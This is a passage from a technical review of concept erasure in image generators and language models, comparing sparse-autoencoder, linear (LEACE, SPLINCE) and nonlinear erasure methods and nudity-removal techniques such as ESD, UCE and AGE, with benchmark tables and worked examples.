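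In the hardest test, each method had to remove one combination of object and style, such as dogs in a cartoon style, while keeping cartoon flowers and dogs in ink. Kim and colleagues tried 50 such combinations. In the table, one consistency score covers pictures that share only the target's style, and the other covers pictures that share only its object. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Target removed | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated pictures kept |
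|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0 | 17.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 |
| SAEmnesia (adapted) | 81.0 | 59.6 | 11.2 | 54.6 |
| SAEParate | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 |

SAeUron mostly damaged the style, while SAEmnesia mostly damaged the object. SAEmnesia was not designed for combinations, so this result is a weak test of it. SAEParate scores far higher on every measure, which is strong evidence that much of the collateral damage from SAE-based erasure comes from the dictionary and not only from the generator. The tradeoff is slightly worse reconstruction, with the share of variance that the dictionary failed to reconstruct rising from 17.2% to 21.7% in a smaller experiment.

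The researchers then divided nudity into "naked woman" and "naked man" and tried to remove each one separately from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated images from sexual prompts in I2P and counted the exposed breasts and genitals.

| Dictionary | Target | Female detections | Male detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 340 | 14 |
| Ordinary SAE | Naked woman | 253 | 19 |
| Ordinary SAE | Naked man | 242 | 15 |
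| SAEParate | Naked woman | 89 | 14 |
| SAEParate | Naked man | 266 | 0 |

The ordinary dictionary barely distinguished naked women from naked men. Whichever it targeted, female detections fell by about a quarter and male detections rose slightly. When targeting naked women, SAEParate removed 74% of the female detections without reducing the male ones. It was less selective when targeting naked men, also eliminating 74 female detections, more than five times the 14 male detections present at the start. With so few male detections, it is also hard to say how reliable the perfect scores for men are.

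### Discovered or imposed

The labels in SAEParate specify where one concept ends and another begins. When the trained dictionary separates the concepts, the generator might already have used that boundary, or the training might have added it.

A dictionary can separate two concepts even when the generator represents them with a shared feature. Suppose the generator represents a nude as skin plus pose, and a statue as skin plus marble. An ordinary dictionary might have a latent for skin, and suppressing it would damage both. A dictionary trained with labels could instead have a "nude" latent whose direction is skin plus pose and a "statue" latent whose direction is skin plus marble. Suppressing the nude latent doesn't affect statues, because that latent isn't active on them. The generator still uses the same skin component for both, but the encoder has learned to distinguish the two kinds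 of picture as they form, so the edit applies only to nudes.

An encoder that reliably tells nudes from statues may be all a developer needs, because the generator can then still produce statues after nudes are removed. For those pictures, it doesn't matter whether the boundary came from the generator itself or from the labels. It matters more for pictures the labels didn't cover, such as an anatomy plate. The plate has to fall on one side of the boundary, and if the boundary came from the labels "nude" and "statue", there is no particular reason for it to fall on the right side.

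The evidence is mixed. The best evidence that sparse autoencoders can discover a separate feature for a harmful concept is Xiahou and colleagues' nudity latent. The public dictionary containing it had no labels for nudity, yet suppressing the latent removed nudity from pictures. The same two latents ranked first in both SDXL-Turbo and SDXL, but this is hardly independent confirmation because SDXL-Turbo was made from SDXL.

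SAEParate's results point somewhat the other way. Adding the contrastive loss to an ordinary encoder raised the share of erased objects from 58.1% to 83.8%, but the average vectors for different concepts stayed almost as similar as before (0.71, down from 0.73). That similarity fell to 0.06 only when the extra nonlinear layer was added. Many researchers assume that the generator reads its features mainly through linear operations. If so, it may not use a boundary that needs an extra nonlinear layer. However, the boundary doesn't depend only on particular wordings. When Kim and colleagues rephrased the test prompts, erasure fell only from 86.2% to 81.3%, and the related pictures survived as well as before.

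A useful control would be to train the same dictionary with shuffled labels, so that each "concept" is an arbitrary mixture of pictures. If the dictionary separated those groups equally well, we could learn little about the generator from its success with real concepts. The experiment on objects and backgrounds described earlier included a similar check, which tested the probes on a network with random weights.

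Even when an SAE is trained without labels, the features it finds depend on its training data. Cywiński and Deja trained one on half of the 50 styles in their benchmark. It erased 99.8% of the styles it had seen and 51% of those it had not. The generator could draw all 50, so the difference came from the SAE's training data. An SAE trained mostly on everyday scenes could similarly lack a latent for surgical photographs, even if the generator can tell them apart from gore.

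### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

How finely a sparse autoencoder divides a concept also depends on the size of its dictionary. A small dictionary might have one latent for nudity, while a larger one has separate latents for nude photographs, nude paintings and nude statues. Researchers call this feature splitting. It could let a developer suppress the photograph latent and keep the statue one, but it also makes it easier to miss part of the target. Cassano and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any concept spread over many latents, even if some of them do not correspond to meaningful subtypes.

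Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a generator represents bare skin as s and a famous painting of Venus as s + p, where p is whatever is specific to the painting. A dictionary could describe the painting with two latents, one for s and one for p, or with a single latent whose direction is s + p. Training favours the single latent because it reconstructs the painting equally well and frees an active latent to represent something else. The skin latent then responds to almost every picture with bare skin except the Venus, because the Venus latent already includes s.

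Absorption makes erasure incomplete. Suppressing the skin latent will work on nearly every test picture, but the Venus latent will still supply the skin when someone asks for that painting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) documented the same pattern in language models. A latent that seemed to mean "begins with S" did not activate on the word "short", because a latent for that word encoded its first letter instead.

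In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no dictionary size at which every latent is a basic unit. When they moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some could replace existing latents, but others improved the reconstruction by adding information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Larger dictionaries therefore do more than split the same concepts into finer parts. They also trained a second autoencoder on the latent directions of the first, and found that many latents in large dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones. For example, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

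A large dictionary for an image generator might likewise contain a separate latent for nude marble statues, combining nudity, marble and sculpture, which the developer could keep. A smaller dictionary might have a single nudity latent that is active on both statues and nude photographs, so suppressing it would affect both. Whether the statues are part of the target would then depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose before training. Leask and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing the size that suits the task, but this means no longer relying on the dictionary to define the boundary of nudity.

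### Recognising a concept and controlling it

An SAE may be good at recognising a concept and still be a poor way to remove it. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, looked for visible damage in pictures from several SAE-based methods, including their own. An automatic judge found artefacts, such as grey blobs, in 57% of SAeUron's pictures and 49.8% of SAEmnesia's, compared with 2% of pictures made without erasure. On a sample of 150 images, human judges found artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's pictures, while the automatic judge found them in 39.5%.

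The large negative multipliers probably cause the damage to the pictures. At typical settings for both SAeUron and SAEmnesia, about 28% of the numbers in the edited activations fell outside the range that the generator normally produces, and later layers had never learned to handle such activations. This damage can occur even if the latent represents only the target, so a spoiled picture doesn't prove that concepts overlap.

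It also makes the benchmark scores harder to interpret, because a spoiled picture counts as a successful erasure. For example, when Xiahou and colleagues tested SAeUron on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier found no nudity in any of the pictures, but the FID on other pictures was 310, against 94 for their own method. In the earlier comparison on COCO captions, SAeUron's FID was only 14.4. The tests used different pictures and settings, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a good score on everyday scenes evidently doesn't guarantee that the method won't damage other kinds of pictures.

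Cassano and colleagues propose using the latents only to find the target. Wherever a latent for the target is active, their method replaces the activation with one copied from another position in the same picture, so every value comes from the generator itself. With SAeUron's latents, this reduced artefacts from 57% to 16.3%, while erasure fell only slightly, from 87.2% to 85.4%. It worked about as well for nudity, with 21 detections compared with 18.

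The method must also replace the positions next to the ones it detects. Without this margin, erasure fell to 49.1%, because information about an object spreads beyond the positions where its latents are active. A wider margin helps remove the whole target but also removes more of what is next to it. Copying from the background can't turn a nude figure into a clothed one, and it helped least with people and dogs, where it hardly reduced artefacts.

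### The record in language models

Earlier work on text reached similar conclusions. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy used SAEs to remove biological knowledge with possible weapons uses from two small language models. Some individual latents clearly concerned biology, and suppressing them made the models fail certain questions with little effect on other subjects. Setting the latents to zero was not enough, so the researchers had to use negative values, as SAeUron later did. When they suppressed many latents to cover more topics, the side effects were at least as large as those of RMU, the method described earlier that pushes activations towards a random direction.

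Two studies from 2025 that Cassano and colleagues summarise were more discouraging. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared methods for recognising concepts in language models and for using those concepts to steer the models. SAEs did worse than simple methods at both tasks, and dictionaries trained with labels consistently did better than those trained without. Methods with labels also generally outperformed SAeUron on images. These results suggest that features found without labels often fail to match the concepts people want to control.

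O'Brien and colleagues edited latents connected with refusal to make a language model decline more harmful requests. The model's safety scores improved, but its performance fell on many unrelated tests, regardless of which latents they edited. If the damage had come only from entanglement between refusal and other abilities, editing latents unrelated to refusal should have caused less of it. The intervention itself is the more likely cause, as with the artefacts in pictures.

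Muhamed and colleagues (2025) got better results in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* by intervening less often. Their method uses latents associated with the dangerous material to detect whether an input concerns it, and changes activations only if it does. Because the model runs unchanged on ordinary inputs, the method avoided much of the general damage and balanced forgetting and usefulness better than the leading alternatives that retrain the model. Inputs near the boundary are still difficult. A student's question about how a virus enters a cell may activate many of the same latents as a question about making the virus more dangerous, and a detector that fails to distinguish the two will block the student's question.

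## Removing a direction from a representation

A sparse autoencoder's latents are not guaranteed to cover all of a target concept. A simpler kind of erasure, which applies one fixed formula to a layer's activations, does have guarantees. The developer can prove that no linear classifier will find the target in the result, and can calculate the minimum damage to any benign concept that tends to occur with the target.

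### When a linear classifier has nothing to use

A linear classifier gives an activation x the score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is an offset. Linear erasure succeeds if no such classifier predicts the concept with a lower average loss than a constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including the squared and logistic losses.

The standard method is least-squares concept erasure, from *LEACE* (2023) by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues. It edits activations so that they have zero covariance with the concept's label. For a yes-or-no concept such as nudity, this means that pictures with and without it have the same average activation, so any linear score has the same average, m, in both groups. Under a convex loss, scores that vary around m within a group do no better on average than m itself, so a linear classifier gains nothing over always answering m. Zero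 covariance is also necessary to prevent such a gain, because if the averages differ in some direction, a classifier that gives that direction a small weight does better than a constant answer.

The guarantee covers average loss but not every use of a score, such as classifying by a threshold. If one group's scores are −1, −1 and 2 and the other's are 1, 1 and −2, both groups average zero, but a threshold at zero still classifies two thirds of the examples correctly.

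Many edits meet the condition. Among those that only multiply by a matrix and add an offset, LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the component along the concept's direction in the rescaled space, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

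Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with averages of zero and variances of 4 and 1, and nude pictures average one unit higher than other pictures on both. LEACE computes t = 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ and subtracts t from both activations. Since t also averages one unit higher for nude pictures, this removes the difference in averages. Deleting the direction (1, 1) would use t = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which also removes the difference but changes the activations by an average squared distance of 2.5, compared with 1.6 for LEACE. LEACE gives the second neuron more weight because the first varies more for reasons unrelated to nudity.

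### What other readers still find

A neural network can use patterns that a linear classifier can't. Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to separate by how far their members lie from that average, as the example with the entanglement score showed.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much this matters on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling". They used LEACE to erase one attribute at a time from the activations of four image models, then trained classifiers to recover it. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a classifier scores a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to fit the edit, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55, because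 the guarantee is exact only for the fitting data. Small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

LEACE therefore suppresses a concept only in the sense that linear classifiers can't detect it. A developer who checks the result with a linear probe on the same data will always see perfect removal, even if a nonlinear classifier could still recover the concept.

### The cost to a correlated concept

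Suppose that a target T and a benign neighbour N have a correlation of r in some collection of pictures. Rescale both to have an average of zero and a variance of one. As *When is correlation transitive?* explains, correlations between such variables are inner products, so each variable behaves like an arrow of length one, and the correlation is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The neighbour can be split into a part along the target and a part at right angles to it:

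N = rT + √(1 − r²)·U

where U also has a variance of one and is uncorrelated with T. Now let R be any reading that is uncorrelated with T. Its correlation with the neighbour is

corr(R, N) = r·corr(R, T) + √(1 − r²)·corr(R, U)

The first term is zero and corr(R, U) can't exceed 1, so the correlation between R and N is at most √(1 − r²). R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives an equivalent rule that if one of three correlations is zero, the squares of the other two can't add up to more than 1.

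The table applies this to three invented collections, each with 100 pictures of nude figures and 100 of clothed ones. The neighbour is sculpture.

| Sculptures among the nudes | Sculptures among the clothed figures | r | Highest possible correlation with sculpture after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

In the second collection, a perfect sculpture reading (1 for a sculpture and 0 for anything else) averages 0.8 over the nudes and 0.2 over the clothed figures. Erasure requires those averages to be equal, so it can't preserve this reading. The best reading it can preserve accounts for 64% of the variation in sculpture. When the correlation between nudity and sculpture is 0.9, that falls to 19%.

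The derivation assumes only that the edit leaves R uncorrelated with the target, so no method that meets this condition can do better. The loss also doesn't depend on how the model stores the two concepts. Storing them at right angles would eliminate interference between overlapping directions, but it wouldn't reduce this loss.

Linear erasure makes only linear readings uncorrelated with the target, so a neural network may still exceed the limit when recognising sculptures. If an edit removes the target completely, no reading is correlated with it, and the limit applies to every reading.

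The value of r depends on which pictures are in the collection. In the first collection, the edit can erase nudity without damaging the sculpture reading at all. But fitting the edit on balanced pictures doesn't remove the tradeoff in other collections. In the second collection, an intact sculpture reading would again help a classifier guess which figures are nude, so nudity would no longer be erased.

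### A collapsed lung and a chest tube

He and colleagues also tested LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They wanted activations that would help detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. A collapsed lung appears in 3,196 of the images, a tube in 1,423, and both in 1,253. These counts give a correlation of about 0.54 between the two, so after information about the tube is erased, a linear prediction of collapsed lung can't have a correlation above about 0.84 with the actual diagnosis.

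With activations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, erasing the tube concept reduced a linear probe's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. (These figures can't be compared directly with 0.84, which is a correlation.) The diagnosis became harder to detect in already treated lungs than in untreated ones, because the edit had to cancel the higher average scores of patients with tubes. A small neural network's AUROC fell by only 0.021, which suggests that most of the diagnostic information remained in a form that the linear probe couldn't use.

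He and colleagues prove that an edit can't equalise the averages both overall and among patients with the same diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the diagnosis. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages only among patients with the same diagnosis. The linear probe then scored 0.865. A nonlinear attacker who knew the diagnosis could detect the tube about as well as after LEACE (0.767 against 0.771). The drawback is that the activations still reveal whatever the diagnosis implies about treatment.

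For the sculptures, the same approach would leave the model able to recognise a sculpture but unable to tell a nude marble from a draped one. That could be acceptable in a search engine for museum objects, but not in a program that has to draw both.

Some linear edits even make a concept easier for a nonlinear classifier to detect. EleutherAI, a research group that develops LEACE, warns that this can happen with a version of LEACE that uses each example's true label. Suppose all activations are whole numbers and the edit subtracts 0.3 from those of every nude picture. The average activations for nude and other pictures may then match, but a nonlinear classifier could identify the nudes by their decimals. He and colleagues found a related problem with an existing method for medical images, which subtracts the average effect of the tube from the representation of each patient who has one. Part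 of that average effect is due to the diagnosis, so the method subtracts too much among patients with the same diagnosis. Compared with no erasure, it raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube within those groups by 0.066 to 0.142.

### Protecting a chosen concept

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to protect a concept that the developer names in advance. Their method, SPLINCE, multiplies the centred activations by a matrix P that satisfies

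P·Cov(x, z) = 0 and P·Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

where z is the target's label and y is the protected one. Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the activations least. If the two covariances point in the same direction, no such matrix exists.

This preserves a covariance rather than a correlation, so it does not avoid the correlation limit. For example, a layer might store T and U from the derivation above as its two numbers, with r = 0.6. A later layer would then read the neighbour as 0.6T + 0.8U.

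| Edit | Activation | Later layer's reading | Covariance with the neighbour | Correlation with the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (T, U) | 0.6T + 0.8U | 1 | 1 |
| LEACE | (0, U) | 0.8U | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| SPLINCE | (0.75U, U) | 1.25U | 1 | 0.8 |

SPLINCE replaces the target with a copy of the signal that remains. This amplifies the remaining signal but recovers none of what was lost, and it raises the average squared change to the activations from 1 to 1.56.

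Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two edits delete the same directions, a linear classifier trained afterwards without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions with either edit. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for such classifiers.

The choice matters more when the later layers are fixed, as they are in a finished language model. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of three Llama models and measured how stereotypes and facts affected whether the model continued a sentence about a worker with "he" or "she". They wanted to remove the effect of stereotypes (a plumber is probably a man) and keep the effect of facts (a waitress is a woman). In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in a profession's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0. After LEACE the figure was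 7.7, and after SPLINCE it was 13.4. Both methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes. In Llama 2 7B, however, SPLINCE exaggerated the effect of facts, raising the figure from 15.7 to 24.3.

A test on the raw pixels of CelebA photographs shows the same tendency. The researchers chose photographs in which smiling and glasses usually went together, then erased smiling while protecting glasses. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them. The method also sometimes fails in a network's middle layers. This is a serious drawback for image generators, because erasure methods usually have to edit those layers.

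### Removing the concept completely

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much of a representation can survive if no reader of any kind can recover the concept. It measures information in bits. Let X be the original activation, Z the edited one and A the concept. Complete erasure means that Z and A share no information, I(Z; A) = 0, and then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right-hand side is the average number of bits someone who knows the concept would still need to identify the original activation.

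Suppose there are four equally likely activations, for a nude standing figure, a nude seated one, a clothed standing one and a clothed seated one. Identifying one of them takes two bits. Nudity accounts for one bit, so an edit that removes all information about nudity can keep at most one. An edit reaches this limit if it maps both standing figures to one output and both seated figures to another. Any edit that keeps more than one bit retains some information about nudity, and one that keeps 1.5 bits retains at least half a bit.

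The proof assumes that the number of possible activations is finite and larger than the number of values of the concept, and that no activation occurs both with and without the concept. Complete erasure is then always possible, but the proposed method keeps as much as the limit allows only if the activations with the concept and those without it have the same list of probabilities, in any order. For example, it can match a 70/30 split with a 30/70 split by pairing the more common activation in one group with the more common one in the other. If the lists differ, the method has to assign some outputs at random and keeps less.

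The limit depends only on the number of bits, not on what they mean. Suppose that 70% of the nude figures stand and the rest sit, while only 30% of the clothed figures stand. The method must pair nude standing figures with clothed seated ones, because each makes up 70% of its group. If half of all the figures are nude, the output gives no information about pose to anyone who doesn't know whether the figure is nude. This is a perfect result by the paper's measure, but a developer who wanted to preserve standing figures would have lost them.

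On artificial data with matching groups, the method reached the theoretical limit with no measurable leakage. When the groups didn't match, it still erased the concept but fell short of the limit. LEACE kept more information but leaked the concept, while two older nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid the concept but lost much of the other information. The researchers also removed gender from word representations and religion from representations of online comments. In these tests, their method leaked less than the alternatives and kept about as much information as the nonlinear ones. Real activations are continuous, so the method has to estimate their probabilities from samples, and the exact guarantee no longer applies.

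### Newer nonlinear erasers

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, say the general problem is largely unsolved and warn that nonlinear edits can damage unrelated information. Their method learns a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations, not just the average, similar across groups. But a projection deletes entire directions, so it also removes anything else that lies along them.

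In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) erase a concept gradually by training a series of small networks. Each network reduces HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence that reaches zero only when the activations and the concept are independent. After each step, they record how well classifiers can still recover the concept and perform a useful task. Earlier methods mapped the activations into a richer space and applied linear erasure there, which protects only against linear classifiers in that space.

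On a set of short biographies, erasing gender made it harder to identify the person's profession. The loss was smaller for DeepSeek, a larger language model, than for the older BERT, and it was mild when the method could use the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link between the concepts. This is compatible with the correlation limit, which sets the minimum loss for a given dataset, since a particular model or method can lose much more.

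The makeup of the collection also mattered in a test on tweets, where the aim was to erase dialect and keep sentiment. More sentiment information was lost as the researchers skewed the sample. At one setting, 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. If the classes were equally large, the correlation between dialect and sentiment was 0.6, as in the second collection in the sculpture table. The researchers attribute the loss to poor estimates of dependence, but we would expect some loss from the correlation alone.

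Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder e and a decoder d with the loss

L = ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ·HSIC(e(x), c)

The decoder receives the concept's value c separately, so the encoder doesn't need to store it. The first term rewards keeping everything else, and the second penalises any trace of the concept. If the reconstruction is perfect and the encoding is fully independent of the concept, the encoding keeps as much information as any independent encoding could. On the biographies, using BERT's activations, their method left profession accuracy at about 74% when gender accuracy was close to chance. Akbari and colleagues' method left it at 61% with profession labels and 56% without.

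The guarantee describes an ideal that training may not reach. It also assumes that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of the concept. Nudity and sculpture would violate this assumption in any collection where the two are correlated. Simai and colleagues say that when the assumption fails, no method can achieve both perfect erasure and perfect preservation. In their simulations, small departures from independence did little damage.

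### From stored activations to new pictures

Except for a lower bound for diffusion models, which concerns the images themselves, these theorems are about activations that someone computes once, edits and passes to a separate model. In an image generator, the edited activations go to the rest of the network, which is nonlinear and already trained, so it may use the patterns that LEACE leaves behind.

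Later layers can also reintroduce the target after it is removed from one layer's activations. Stable Diffusion's denoiser receives the prompt through many cross-attention layers at every denoising step, so the word "naked" still reaches the later layers. Belrose and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in language models by applying LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. When they used it to remove information about parts of speech, the models became worse at predicting text.

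Even complete erasure wouldn't necessarily stop a generator from drawing the target. Suppose a model drew a nude figure in 30% of its pictures whether the prompt asked for a naked person or a clothed one. The pictures would contain no information about which one the prompt had asked for, so the erasure would be perfect in the sense of the theorems. To get only clothed figures, the developer would have to steer the model by pushing its activations towards "clothed".

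Simai and colleagues' decoder can do this because it accepts a new value for the concept. They used it to steer Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, away from toxic text. At a mild setting, average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 3.81. The strongest setting reduced toxicity to 0.018, but perplexity rose to 6.86, about twice its original value, and the similarity between the prompt and the continuation fell from 0.387 to 0.263.

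## What image generators lose when nudity is erased

The theorems about linear erasure can't predict how a generator's images will change, so researchers have to erase nudity and examine what the model generates afterwards. They often compare their methods with two by Rohit Gandikota and colleagues. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion, 2023) trains the denoiser to move its output away from the target concept, and UCE (Unified Concept Editing, 2024) calculates new cross-attention weights directly.

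### How ESD and UCE work

Classifier-free guidance normally amplifies what the prompt adds to the noise prediction. ESD reverses it. A frozen copy of the original model supplies a training goal g, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, write as

g = ε*(z_t) − η · (ε*(z_t, c) − ε*(z_t))

Here ε*(z_t) is the original model's prediction without a prompt, ε*(z_t, c) is its prediction for the target c, and η sets the strength. Training reduces ‖ε_θ(z_t, c) − g‖², the squared distance between the new model's prediction for the target and the goal g.

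Suppose that, for one number in the grid, the original model predicts 2 without a prompt and 5 for "nudity". The word adds 3, so with η = 1 the new model is trained to predict 2 − 3 = −1 for "nudity". At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's final prediction was 2 + 7.5 × 3 = 24.5. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 2, the new model's final prediction is 2 + 7.5 × (−1 − 2) = −20.5, so the word "nudity" now pushes the picture away from nudity.

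UCE changes only the matrices that turn words into keys and values. For each such matrix W, it minimises

Σ_{c in E} ‖Wc − W_old c*‖² + Σ_{c in P} ‖Wc − W_old c‖²

E contains the words to erase, c* is the replacement for each of them, and P contains the words to protect. The first sum makes "nude" produce the vectors that "clothed" used to produce, and the second keeps the protected words as they were. Because W enters only through squared errors, the best matrix has an exact formula and no training is necessary:

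W = (Σ_E W_old c* cᵀ + Σ_P W_old c cᵀ) · (Σ_E c cᵀ + Σ_P c cᵀ)⁻¹

The same matrix, W, handles every word, so changing it for one word affects others. Suppose a model represents each word as two numbers, and W is the single row (10, 5). "Nude" is (1, 0), "statue" is (0.6, 0.8) and "swimmer" is (0.8, 0.6). The developer wants W to map "nude" to 2 instead of 10.

| Word | Original output | "Nude" changed, nothing protected | "Nude" changed, "statue" protected |
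|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Statue | 10 | 5.2 | 10 |
| Swimmer | 11 | 4.6 | 8.2 |

The third column uses the smallest change to W that gives the right output for "nude". Protecting the statue also helps the swimmer, whose vector is similar, but the swimmer still loses a quarter of its original output. Real word vectors have 768 numbers, which leaves more room to protect words, but a developer still has to think of which words to protect.

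### A weaker word or a lost ability

Erasure can work by stopping the word "nude" from having its usual effect or by removing the model's ability to draw a naked body. UCE mostly does the first, since it edits only the denoiser's cross-attention weights. ESD has a version for each approach: ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the others. Researchers generally use ESD-u for nudity, which makes sense because most I2P prompts don't mention nudity.

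Counting body parts in generated images doesn't show whether a model has lost the concept of nudity or is suppressing it. Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly erased content from models that passed the usual tests, so a low count often reflects suppression.

The two outcomes also put different benign requests at risk. If only the model's response to the word "nude" has changed, "a nude marble statue" is at risk, but a request for an anatomy plate may be safe if it never uses the word. If the model has become worse at drawing bodies, it will also draw the anatomy plate and the swimmer less well.

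A little evidence about this comes from images of dogs. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased one breed at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked whether pictures of other breeds were still recognisable. After they erased the bluetick, a kind of hound, accuracy on the other breeds was 67% with ESD-x and 48% with ESD-u. After they erased the Chesapeake Bay retriever, it was 50% with ESD-x and 42% with ESD-u. On flowers, however, the two versions differed by at most four percentage points.

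### What to draw instead

UCE needs a replacement for the target concept, and many other methods also use one, even if it is only an empty prompt. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* describes a common objective in which one term pulls the model's prediction for the target towards its prediction for the replacement, and another keeps its prediction for a neutral concept from changing. The researchers tested how the choice of replacement affects other concepts, using 25 objects in five groups and 500 pictures of each object.

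They erased one object from each group seven times, with a different replacement each time. For the English springer, a breed of dog, a synonym did the least damage but also erased the least. An empty prompt and an unrelated object did similar amounts of damage. In all five groups, the other concepts survived best when the replacement was a close relative, such as the Clumber spaniel. We would expect this, because drawing one spaniel in place of another requires a smaller change to the model than drawing something without a dog.

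At each training step, AGE searches for a replacement for the target concept by finding the mixture of concepts that makes the combined loss largest. A synonym gives a small loss because its prediction is already close to the target's, and an unrelated concept gives a small loss because the erasure barely affects it. The search therefore tends to settle on concepts closely related to the target. When AGE erased five of ten kinds of object, a classifier's top five guesses still included the right answer for 95.6% of pictures of the other five, down from 97.6% before erasure. The figure was 56.1% for ESD and 49.5% for UCE.

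For nudity, AGE's search for replacement concepts passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy". NudeNet then found exposed body parts in 1.5% of the pictures AGE produced from the I2P prompts, compared with 2.4% for ESD and 3.4% for UCE. AGE left more exposed feet than the other methods. The researchers explain that its replacements are strongly associated with feet but only weakly with breasts and genitals, so AGE preserved feet even though no one had specified that they were acceptable.

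A 2026 revision of *SELECT*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, compares three kinds of replacement for nudity, all using the erasure method SPEED. The first is an empty prompt, and the second is "a person wearing clothes". The third, chosen by the paper's own procedure, describes a fully dressed person at work, such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves". The table gives NudeNet's detections on the I2P prompts and FID on everyday scenes from COCO.

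| Replacement | All detections | Female breasts and genitals of either sex | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 647 | 291 | – |
| Empty prompt | 265 | 129 | 40.9 |
| "A person wearing clothes" | 75 | 38 | 25.8 |
| Dressed worker | 15 | 5 | 31.6 |

Leaving the replacement prompt empty gave the worst results on every measure. Using a dressed worker as the replacement removed far more nudity than using "a person wearing clothes" but did more damage to everyday scenes. With MACE, another erasure method, the same change reduced nudity detections from 80 to 33 but raised FID from 9.2 to 14.3. Perhaps using a gardener as the replacement adds overalls and flower beds to unrelated pictures.

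The choice of replacement matters more for erasing some concepts than others. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues copied one cross-attention layer at a time from an erased model into the original and measured how much the target concept weakened. For celebrities, a few of the 16 layers accounted for most of the effect. For objects and artists' styles, the effect was spread across more layers, and erasure failed more often when the replacement was poorly chosen. The effect was also more spread out for "dog" than for "corgi". They did not trace nudity, but it is at least as broad a concept as "dog", so its erasure may be just as sensitive to the choice of replacement.

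### Seventeen ways to remove nudity

*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest comparison of methods for erasing nudity. It compares seventeen variants of these methods, all applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, on four measures.

- **Nudity removed** is the success rate on 200 I2P prompts associated with nudity.
- **Composition** is the average score on T2I-CompBench++, a test of whether pictures have the right colours, shapes, textures, numbers and positions. A typical request is "a green banana and a brown dog". None of the prompts mentions nudity.
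- **Neutral rewrites** are the same 200 I2P prompts after ChatGPT had removed the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man". A model that answers questions about pictures scored how well each result matched its prompt.
- **FID** uses 10,000 COCO captions. The original model scores 17.9.

The composition and rewrite columns give the change from the original model's score.

| Method | Nudity removed | Composition | Neutral rewrites | FID |
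|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% | 73.1 |
| Scissorhands | 100% | −63.2% | −80.6% | 49.5 |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −74.4% | 23.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | −64.5% | 18.5 |
| ResAlign-s | 100% | −5.7% | −41.4% | 18.7 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% | 18.5 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% | 18.3 |
| RECE | 97.5% | −5.1% | −12.1% | 17.8 |
| Receler | 95.0% | −6.7% | −4.0% | 18.2 |
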